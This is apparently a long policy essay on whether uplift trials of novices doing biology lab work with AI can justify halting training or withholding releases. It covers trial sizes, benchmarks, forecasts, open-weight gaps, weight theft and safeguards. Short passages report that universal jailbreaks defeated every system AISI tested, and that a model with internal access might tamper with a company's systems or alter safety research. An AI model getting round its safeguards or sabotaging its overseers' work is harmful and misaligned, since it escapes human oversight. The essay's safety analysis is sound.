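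Halting first also gives developers a reason to want the trial finished, because their chips sit idle until the result arrives. If they could keep training in the meantime, they would gain from every delay. A halted company would have good reason to pay for a permanent laboratory team, which might ease the shortage of people who can run such trials.

The change also affects how large a trial has to be. When a trial triggers a halt, a small study favours the developer, because it may miss a real effect. When a trial lifts one, the developer has to show that uplift is below the danger level, so a small study with a wide margin of error leaves the halt in place. Suppose the danger level is an uplift of 20 points and 5% of novices succeed without AI. In the earlier formula for the size of a trial, the gap to detect is now the one between the true uplift and 20 points. For an 80% chance of showing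 that a model is below the danger level, the trial needs

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.15² ≈ 48 people per group if the true uplift is 5 points, and

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.16) / 0.05² ≈ 652 people per group if it is 15 points.

A fairly harmless model can pass a trial smaller than Active Site's, but a model close to the danger level would need a very large trial to pass. A cautious regulator would want the most evidence about models close to that level.

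Active Site's result would have passed, because its upper limit was about 6 points. The trial was too small to detect a doubling of novices' success, but it could rule out a much bigger effect.

### What an existing model can show about a forbidden one

That result concerned the models of summer 2025, however. During a halt, researchers can only test a permitted model and argue from it to the next. To allow a step, they need

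measured uplift + error + largest likely gain from the step ≤ danger level.

With an error of 8 points and a gain of at most 2 per step, developers could continue until the measured uplift reached 10 points. But regulators control computation or loss, not uplift, so they need to know how much uplift a given step in either can add, which is the same slope that forecasters lack. If a step added 10 points instead of 2, a model with a measured uplift of 10 would reach the danger level of 20, or exceed it if the trial had measured too low.

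If nobody can bound the gain from the next step, the trial can't justify lifting the halt. States would then have to keep the limit indefinitely or raise it without knowing the risk. Raising it in small steps makes a large gain less likely, but laboratory success is prone to jump when better advice removes a single obstacle.

Researchers could look for such obstacles without training a stronger model. In one arm of a trial, novices doing a harmless task could send their questions to human specialists instead of an AI model. If they still failed because they lacked manual skill, a model that gave equally good advice would probably not help much either. If nearly all succeeded, the permitted model's poor advice was the main obstacle, and the next step would be risky. The trial would provide direct evidence about a model that nobody has trained, but not a firm ceiling on how much it could help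 novices, since a future model might teach better than the specialists or answer far more questions.

Trial results also can't justify lifting every kind of halt. Pachocki's condition concerns people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour, which a count of successful novices doesn't measure. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that a method is unlikely to appear soon. This is too pessimistic for biological misuse, because a trial can provide fairly strong evidence about small steps. But it is a serious objection to using the same trial to lift a limit that also exists to prevent loss of control.

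### Unnecessary halts and lost benefits

A limit that doesn't depend on evidence of harm will sometimes stop harmless models. The Active Site trial found that the models it tested gave novices no significant help, but a limit of 10^25 training operations would probably have prohibited them.

Defenders of default halts can accept some needless halts, because they expect a needless halt to do far less harm than a dangerous model. Starting with a low ceiling and raising it in steps, with trials between them, also reduces the number of needless halts, because each trial shows whether the last step was as risky as regulators feared. This approach is slow, but regulators can recover from its mistakes.

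The lost benefits are harder to dismiss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he expects AI to bring great gains in medicine and science and in reducing poverty. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. He still wants to slow down, and his principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human direction.

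A halt in training leaves existing models in use and could make more computation available to their users. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes restricting the share of a company's computation that goes into making models more capable. In its illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% of the company's computation serves customers. People would still miss out on benefits that only stronger models could provide. If those models would have led to new treatments, some patients would die during the delay, and supporters of a default halt have to count those deaths against it.

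### Limits and better algorithms

Better algorithms make any fixed limit on computation less strict every year. By Anthropic's 2025 estimates, algorithms and improvements after pretraining together yield a gain of 2.8 × 3 = 8.4-fold a year. To hold models at the level that 10^26 operations could produce at the start, the limit would have to fall to

10^26 / 8.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 operations after one year, and

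10^26 / 8.4² ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 after two.

Each reduction brings more companies and smaller clusters under the rule, and inspectors have more places to check.

This may already be a problem. Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. In response, backslashN (2026) warned in *backslashN's Shortform* that agreements relying on inspections of large clusters could fail. Some of them assume that no unmonitored cluster is big enough to train a dangerous model. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". If so, a limit at 10^26 would still apply to the leading companies' strongest models, though perhaps not to those of companies that follow a year later.

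*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes letting regulators revise limits quickly, without waiting for new legislation. The European Commission can already do this under the AI Act. A limit on loss needs less revision than a limit on compute when pretraining improves, but not when other methods improve.

Companies can also keep discovering better methods during a halt and use them all when it ends. Lorica lists this among Anthropic's concerns about limiting pretraining. Stein-Perlman adds that another country might steal the accumulated methods, which could end the halt suddenly. Larsen and colleagues reply that a burst of progress afterwards makes the halt harmful only if the harm from the burst outweighs the benefit of the time gained, and that regulators can lift limits gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on algorithms as well. Dean and Larsen's scheme does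 this by restricting the computation that the research uses, with companies logging every task their chips perform. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even when companies try to cheat.

### States that want evidence of harm

The hardest objection to answer is that states will not agree to stop before anyone has shown them a danger. The history of drug regulation supports this objection. Congress had been considering stronger drug laws before 1937 but passed one only after the poisonings, and it passed the 1962 amendments only after another drug, thalidomide, had caused birth defects. Rivalry makes restraint harder still, and one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause is the fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

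Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei himself thinks the United States has room to take reasonable precautions, because it has a lead and other ways to restrain China, such as controls on chip exports. These arguments support a short halt better than a long one, since Chinese companies also make their own discoveries.

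A laboratory trial could give reluctant governments the evidence they want without anyone coming to harm. If novices using an existing model succeeded at a rate close to the danger level, states would have a reason to adopt a limit on the next generation of models, and wouldn't need another trial each time a developer reached that limit. They might then agree on the limit before a disaster prompts them to.

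## Whether quick tests predict what people can do in a laboratory

A forecast can justify a halt only if quick tests, such as benchmarks, roughly predict how much a model will help people in a laboratory. Default halts also require this, because regulators who have tested a permitted model on novices still have to judge the next model by its expected scores. The most useful evidence dates from 2025, when two groups of researchers gave novices largely the same AI models and got very different results.

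### The same models at a desk and in a laboratory

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight kinds of biology problem to solve at a computer, the longest taking up to 13 hours. Most of the researchers came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, alternately with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without.

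Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts attempted. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so that comparison may make the novices look better than they are.

The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the participants in the Active Site trial could use all three as well. Active Site had its models' filters switched off. Zhang and colleagues' participants faced the usual safeguards, but 89.6% of them reported little difficulty in getting what they needed. Neither weaker models nor stricter filters can therefore explain why AI helped so much less in the laboratory:

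| What novices had to do | Success with AI, relative to without | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-based biology problems | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| A typical laboratory task (pooled estimate) | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The ranges in the first two rows do not quite overlap. The ratio of the two estimates is 4.16 / 1.42 ≈ 2.9, so AI helped about three times as much at the desk as in the laboratory. Combining the two margins of error gives a range of about 1.3 to 6.5 for this ratio. The comparison is rough because accuracy on questions and completion of a laboratory task are different quantities. But applying the desk ratio to the laboratory would have predicted that 6.6% × 4.16 ≈ 27% of the AI group would succeed at all three core tasks, and only 5.2% did.

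The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar ratio for written work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This is compatible with the Active Site result, where a few novices in each group succeeded. Applying a halt rule requires knowing how many novices succeed with AI and how many would have succeeded without it.

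### Where the help disappeared

Zhang and colleagues gave participants finished questions, written by someone who understood the subject, which they could pass to a model. But the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. Active Site gave participants only a goal. They had to work out what to ask, notice when an answer was wrong and carry out the advice by hand, and a mistake at any of these steps could keep them from benefiting from the model's help.

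*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while people without AI became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

The AI group did get further through the work. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people advance. The 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, the result suggests that quick tests may be better at predicting how far novices get than whether they finish. Active Site pointed out that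 a trial can also measure progress through steps more precisely than completion, since about half of the participants pass a typical step and only about 6% finished everything.

### What forecasters expected

Expert judgement did no better than the desk ratio. Parry and colleagues asked three groups to predict the share of novices who would succeed at all three core tasks. These were their median answers, before anyone had told them the result:

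| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated beginners. They expected nearly a third of novices to succeed without AI. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, which is closer to the pooled estimate of 1.42 than the superforecasters' 2 or the whole panel's 2.25. They may have judged the models reasonably well but underestimated how hard their own work is to learn.

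If a halt had depended on forecasts, the choice of panel would have determined whether training stopped. With the danger level set at 25% success, as in the earlier examples, the forecasts from the virologists and from the panel as a whole would have triggered a halt, although only 5.2% of novices using the models actually succeeded. The superforecasters' forecast would not have triggered one, even with a 5-point allowance for error. This comparison doesn't show that regulators should always prefer superforecasters, because the groups were small, the differences between them were not statistically significant, and all three groups were predicting the same trial.

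After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate in a 2026 repeat was 7%, and half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. The forecasts agree much more closely than the evidence supports, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%.

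Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what a larger effect would mean outside the laboratory. The median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did a trillion dollars of damage. This rose to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. Forecasters therefore expected a fivefold increase in the success rate to roughly double the risk. One likely reason the risk rose less than the success rate is that the question included accidental releases, which have little to do with novices. States negotiating a danger level could use conditional forecasts like these to connect a trial's result to the harm that a halt is meant to prevent.

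### Mistakes that newer models no longer make

The forecasters made their predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in November 2026. The team found that only 29 members of the AI group had a workable plan for cloning. The rest lacked one because they had made wrong choices at a computer, often after bad advice from a model. Of the 29, 12 succeeded. The team also found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse than 2026 models do.

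Active Site had chosen its models partly for their high scores on benchmarks that included cloning problems, but the models still gave novices wrong advice about cloning. The benchmark's questions were clear and complete, while beginners often leave out information the model needs. Poor laboratory technique therefore explains only part of the gap between test scores and laboratory results, and a quick test built from beginners' questions might narrow it.

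Two facts limit how much this matters. First, people without AI asked for the right materials about as often as the AI group, and slightly more of them completed the cloning task, so the bad advice left the AI group roughly where it would have been with no advice. Second, cloning was only one of three core tasks. Only 18% of the AI group succeeded at virus production, so even if everyone had cloned perfectly, at most 18% could have succeeded at all three, unless the time saved had helped them with the other tasks. That maximum is well above the 7% that forecasters expect in 2026, but below a danger level of 25%. Wrong advice may have held people back in virus production too, and if so, better models would also raise the maximum.

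### Putting old questions to new models

Researchers can also use stored conversations to test newer models. Active Site's AI group sent an average of 23 messages per person per day, or roughly 65,000 over the whole trial. Researchers can give one of these messages, with the conversation before it, to a model that did not exist in 2025. An expert then marks both the new answer and the original model's answer, or a program compares both with a known solution.

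A developer could run thousands of these questions in a day, without a laboratory or new participants, on any checkpoint with enough post-training to hold a conversation. Unlike expert-written benchmarks, the questions keep the novices' own wording, including their misunderstandings and omissions.

Its results could narrow a forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model's advice gave 48 of the 60 people who asked for cloning materials a workable plan to start with, instead of 29. If none of the extra 19 could do the manual work, 12 people would still succeed, or 16% of the group of 77. If they were as capable as the first 29, about 8 of them would succeed, making 20 people, or 26%. The forecast for this task would then run from 16% to 26%, and all of that range would come from uncertainty about what people do after getting good advice.

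Replaying the questions to a new model can't reduce this uncertainty, because nobody acts on the new answers. A participant might have misunderstood better advice, distrusted it, or followed it and then ruined the sample. The recorded conversations also quickly stop making sense once the new model's answers differ, because each later message responds to the old model's answers. A better model's reply might include a question about a missing detail, which nobody is there to answer. Researchers could have another AI model play the novice, but then they would be testing a guess about how novices behave.

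The records also lack the questions that nobody thought to ask in 2025. People who are more used to AI will ask for different things, and will probably show models more pictures of their work. Old questions also become public. Rodriguez and colleagues published the correct choices for the cloning step, so these may be in later models' training data. To keep the test useful, whoever holds the records would need to keep a large share of them secret.

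### Benchmark tasks that still tell models apart

Developers rely heavily on benchmarks in the meantime. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) counted the biological risk tests that companies described in their reports. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models already had near-perfect scores on most of the public benchmarks.

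Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, examined for RAND which tasks can still show what new models can do that older ones couldn't. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

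P = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − d)),

where θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and k is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information that one answer gives about ability is k² × P × (1 − P). This is greatest when P is one half. For a question that a model answers correctly 99% of the time, it is about 25 times smaller.

Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, but that a harder group still does. Recent models had improved most on difficult tasks that are linked in theory to real-world risk. A forecaster should therefore discard the easy tasks, whose flat scores could suggest that progress has stopped, and follow the hard ones. But a task that clearly separates two models may not show which of them would help a novice more. Only trials with people can test whether the hard tasks are in fact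 linked to real-world risk.

The content of the tasks matters as well as their difficulty. Ho and Berg criticise a part of LAB-Bench in which models look for errors that the test's makers inserted into published protocols. Someone with bad intentions could use the correct protocol, so it is unclear what a good score implies. They consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative, because its questions cover practical laboratory problems that are hard to look up. Experts average only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

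Several newer tests try to come closer to real work:

- *LabBench*, which has no connection with LAB-Bench despite the name, uses 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria.
- OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a set of 100 routine tasks with raw data, designed to reflect the failed experiments and unclear images that tidier benchmarks leave out.
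- In tests that OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2, described by Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, the model predicted the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments and worked through a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms.

Reilly and colleagues' result is the most relevant to uplift. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A trained biologist could often supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't. The same model may therefore assist an expert well but a beginner poorly, and a single benchmark score wouldn't show the difference. The test is small, and Gamow Labs, the company that produced it, is looking for partners in this work. None of these newer tests requires a person to carry out the advice.

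### The dispute over hands-on skill

People who doubt that AI will help novices build weapons usually point to tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If this is the main obstacle, even perfect advice will not help a beginner much, and benchmark scores could keep rising for years while novices do little better in the laboratory.

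The Active Site trial gives this view considerable support. About 94% of participants didn't finish, even with a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. Of the 29 people in the AI group who had a workable plan for cloning, 17 failed. Participants also preferred YouTube to any single AI model, which fits this view because videos show movements that text can only describe. The trial was also easier than a real project, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed.

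Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, make the best opposing case, drawing on some 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. They argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different lengths of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and needs weeks to months to carry out a whole protocol or recognise common failures. Learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions takes months to years by their estimate, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic ones.

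Those skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and each year about 7,500 students, including schoolchildren, enter an international competition in engineering living systems. Jia and colleagues add that good training material is easy to find and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error.

The trial supports them on one point. Its designers expected cell culture to be difficult because people normally learn it from a teacher in person, yet 55% of novices without AI succeeded. More than 80% failed at cloning, which begins with a puzzle that anyone could solve at a desk. If hands-on skill were the only obstacle, the results should have been closer to the reverse.

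The low overall success rate doesn't help to decide whether quick tests predict laboratory performance, because sceptics and their critics would both have expected most participants to fail. Participants had to learn several techniques without a teacher in 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. By Jia and colleagues' own estimates, many would still have been learning when the trial ended.

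Both explanations create a problem for a halt rule. If novices mainly lacked good advice, the next models may supply it, and a result showing no uplift would soon be out of date. If they mainly lacked practice, a patient person can get it. More practice would also help people without AI, so the success rate might rise while uplift stayed the same, which is another reason to state the danger level as a success rate.

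Much of the evidence for concern comes from one organisation, SecureBio. Its staff took part in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the reanalysis and the article on tacit knowledge, and it also produced the Virology Capabilities Test. That doesn't make any of the evidence wrong, but confirmation from a laboratory with no stake in the argument would be very valuable.

### Trials that would settle the question

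No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models. METR has compared two of them on a software task with human participants, and a similar trial in biology could resolve much of the dispute. Researchers would randomly assign novices to models from mid-2025 or from 2026 and have them repeat the cloning task.

The two sides can say in advance what they expect. If bad advice was the main obstacle, success with the newer models should rise from 16% towards the 32% calculated earlier for a group that always chose correctly. If hands-on skill was the main obstacle, many more people should start with a workable plan, but success should stay near 16%. The formula used above gives the size of trial needed for an 80% chance of telling 16% from 32%:

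7.85 × (0.1344 + 0.2176) / 0.16² ≈ 108 people per group.

That is 216 people, about 40% more than Active Site recruited. Another group that continued for 16 weeks would show how much of the remaining failure was due to lack of practice.

Finding out whether a particular quick test predicts uplift takes more generations of models. With three generations, a benchmark unrelated to uplift has a one in six chance of ranking the models correctly by uplift. With four, the chance is one in 24, and with five, one in 120. These odds hold only if researchers name the benchmark before the trial. If they instead checked 20 unrelated benchmarks after a trial with four generations, they should expect about one (20/24 ≈ 0.8) to rank the models correctly.

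Ranking models in the correct order isn't enough either. Benchmark scores rise with almost every generation, and uplift probably does too, so ranking models by release date would pass the same test. Models that break this pattern are more informative, such as one that is strong in general but weak in biology, or an older model that beats a newer one on beginners' questions. A trial should deliberately include some of these. It should also compare the forecasts with simple guesses. In 2025, a prediction of no uplift would have been wrong by 1.4 points, while the panel's medians implied an uplift of 15 points and were wrong by about 16. Predicting no uplift will eventually fail, and a halt rule has to catch that when it happens, but until then a forecasting method that can't beat that prediction shouldn't be used to decide whether to stop a training run.

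In his post for METR, Righetti called the predictions registered for the Active Site trial a very useful reference point. Future predictions should cover each model, group and task, and should give ranges as well as single numbers. With five generations of models and the six outcomes that Active Site reported, forecasters would make 30 predictions for the groups with AI. If they were 90% confident in each range, about 27 of the results should fall inside the ranges. If only 18 did, the ranges would be far too narrow, and a halt rule based on them would need a much larger allowance for error.

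## Whether the danger begins when a model is trained or when it is released

While forecasts remain this unreliable, developers will often learn how much a model helps novices only after they have trained it. They may still be able to prevent harm at that point, because a model can't help novices who have no access to it. If the danger begins at release, developers can respond to a late trial by withholding the model, so the evidence lag matters much less.

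A rule that restricts release instead of training would also cost a company less, because it would hold back one model without stopping the company's research. The decision would be based on a trial of that model instead of a prediction about its successor. But the argument for such a rule works only if nobody can misuse the model before release. If the trial's result comes after release, the developer must also be able to withdraw the model.

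### When a slow trial is tolerable

In his post for METR, Righetti limited his proposal for twice-yearly trials to releases that developers can reverse, for example by tightening a closed model's safeguards. He thought a few months of higher risk might be tolerable if misuse was unlikely. He said this reasoning fails when nobody can reverse the release, when the stakes between trials are intolerably high, or when the next trial is too far away.

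The total risk depends heavily on whether a release can be reversed, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model adds 0.1 percentage points a month to the chance of a catastrophe. If a trial reveals this after 2.5 months and the developer fixes it at once, the model has added about 0.25 points in total. If nobody can withdraw the model and people use it for five years, it adds about 6 points. If the monthly risk were 2 points, even the 2.5 months would add about 5 points, which few governments would accept to get better evidence.

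### Closed models behind safeguards

A developer can withdraw a closed model quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to the broadcaster DW. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* attributes the order to fears that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities, and says the company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two weeks later. A developer could withdraw a model over biological risk in the same way, but anyone who had already saved a workable plan would still have it.

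Tightening safeguards is less drastic, and developers do it often. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test with 542 expert-written prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Over three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came to refuse almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts without refusing more of the harmless ones. In the same period, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 started refusing fewer. A regulator that approved a release because of the model's safeguards would therefore have to keep testing them.

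The safeguards also have to exist before the trial's result arrives. Righetti noted that the filters companies use against biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build. A developer that starts building them only after a bad result adds those months to the delay from the trial itself, or has to withdraw the model until they are ready.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. Finding and applying a jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The jailbroken systems answered about as accurately as similar models without safeguards. AISI expects a novice to take far longer, so safeguards reduce the number of people who can misuse a model but don't make it harmless.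 Active Site obtained its result with the filters off, so that result describes what novices could do after a jailbreak.

### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Users can also cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. Few users may need to do so, since the open-weight model that refused most often in SecureBio's test still refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts.

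A trial of an open-weight model has to finish before the weights are published. This is more practical when the developer offers the model over the internet first, as some do. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro online in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. A halt rule could require a laboratory trial between the two releases and extend that interval to about 75 days, the time a standing team would need.

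Open-weight models also limit the benefit of holding back a closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out, 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months for early 2026, and a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability in October.

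If researchers start a trial on the day a closed model comes out, they have until an equally capable open-weight model appears to act on the result:

| Estimate of the gap | Length | 75-day trial | 237 days, as for Active Site's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at publication (Raschka) | 64 days | 11 days late | 173 days late |
| Best open-weight model on 3 December (Raschka) | 93 days | 18 days early | 144 days late |
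| Average for early 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 122 days | 47 days early | 115 days late |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 198 days | 123 days early | 39 days late |

A standing team would usually finish in time, but sometimes with only weeks to spare. Starting before release would give it more time, and Raschka points out that companies may have private models at a given level of capability well before they sell one. None of these estimates measures how much models help people in a laboratory, where the gap could be longer or shorter.

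Because of this gap, a trial of a closed model can also give early warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. If novices did alarmingly well with a new closed model, governments would have a strong reason to keep developers from releasing the weights of the next models to match it. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, so the United States and China would have to share trial results and act on them together.

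### Stolen weights and internal use

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. The theft can happen before release, and the company may never notice it. If an uplift trial then shows that the model is dangerous, the company can withhold the model or even delete it, but the thief still has a copy. Where theft is likely, the danger begins during training, as soon as a checkpoint is good enough to be worth stealing.

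When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had more than 100 security controls on its weights, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than states. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the limit is ten megabytes a second, copying them takes

2 × 10^12 / 10^7 = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

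At one megabyte a second, copying the model's weights takes 23 days, which gives staff much longer to notice. The sizes and speeds here are invented, and Anthropic called its own transfer limits preliminary. Rival states negotiating an agreement have to consider theft by intelligence services, which are stronger attackers than these controls were mainly designed to stop.

Companies also use new models themselves before release. Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before its staff began widely using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. A laboratory trial takes too long to fit into a 24-hour review.

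This early use probably adds little risk of biological misuse by novices. If one person in a million is a would-be mass killer, as assumed earlier, a company with 5,000 employees would have 0.005 such people on average. But Anthropic also assesses the risk that a model with broad access inside an organisation will tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. That risk begins with internal use, and an uplift trial doesn't measure it.

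A state could keep a model for its own weapons programme and never release it. The model's users would be trained teams with good equipment, so a trial on novices would be a poor measure of the danger. Other states also couldn't run a trial, because they would have no access to the model. Blocking release would not protect them, so they would have to prevent the training, or at least detect it through the chips it needs.

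### Uplift that grows after training

Even if a closed model is never stolen or leaked, a trial conducted soon after training may underestimate its uplift, because users are still gaining practice with it and outsiders are still building tools for it.

These gains can be large in software. AISI compared models in a basic set-up with the best agents that outside developers had built from them, using additions such as better instructions and access to other programs. In late 2024, these additions raised the average success rate on a set of programming problems by almost 40%. New models in the basic set-up had not matched the best agents from the previous generation, so the additions improved performance at least as much as a new generation of models did. In a separate test of hacking skills, AISI staff raised one model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points with two weeks of work. The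 advantage of outside tools on the programming problems has since narrowed, though AISI could not tell whether this is a real trend or the test has become too easy.

Tools may add less in a laboratory, where a person still has to do the work. The evidence on practice is mixed. In AISI's internal studies, novices who consulted the model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed, but Active Site found no significant link between consulting the model and success in cell culture. Motivated people may both ask more questions and work harder, so neither result shows how much practice itself helps.

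Suppose a trial at release measures an uplift of 12 points, the danger level is 20, and practice and new tools add half a point a month. The model reaches the danger level after

(20 − 12) / 0.5 = 16 months,

without any further training. With a closed model, researchers could start another 75-day trial in the thirteenth month and have the result in time. If the first trial could have missed the true figure by 8 points, though, the model might have been at the danger level from the start, and the second trial should come much sooner.

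Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a later trial can't inform the decision to release it, so the trial before publication has to estimate the most uplift the model will ever give. Researchers could get closer to that estimate by adding a group with months of practice and the best available tools, but they can't test tools that nobody has invented yet.

### Two decisions made without trial evidence

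Anthropic has twice restricted a finished model before the results of any laboratory trial of it were available. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter safeguards the company adopted with Claude Opus 4, including filters that check questions and answers in real time and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these safeguards. In a statement quoted by Ho and Berg, it said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 is its name for the level of danger that calls for these safeguards.

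Ho and Berg found no strong evidence in the companies' tests that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought the decision largely justified, because the tests couldn't rule it out. Active Site later found no significant help from a set of models that included Opus 4, but its paper appeared about nine months after that model's release. If Anthropic had waited for the paper, it would have had to keep Opus 4 off the market until then or sell it with weaker protection.

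Anthropic's decision to use the safeguards shows that a developer can act under uncertainty when the action does little harm and is easy to reverse. The safeguards used some extra computation and blocked some legitimate questions, but Anthropic could remove them if they proved unnecessary. A needless halt in training would be far more disruptive, so the same evidence might not justify one. Anthropic didn't stop training, and it had released Opus 4.1 by August.

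Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview, withholding it from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from known biological and chemical weapons "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place, and noted that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model.

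The evidence came quickly because a model can demonstrate its hacking ability without human help. Within weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. SecureBio doubts that a biological danger would be as easy to recognise, because causing harm also takes materials and laboratory work, and the help models give would probably increase gradually. It calls the Mythos restriction an ad hoc success that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

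The restriction gained only a little time. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, behind safeguards, 63 days after announcing the restriction. A 75-day trial that began with the announcement would have ended after the release, but one that began with the first internal use in February would have ended a month before it. In November, anyone could download a model that matched Mythos 5 on three new tests of hacking ability, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That was about five months after Anthropic had released Mythos 5, mostly to vetted organisations.

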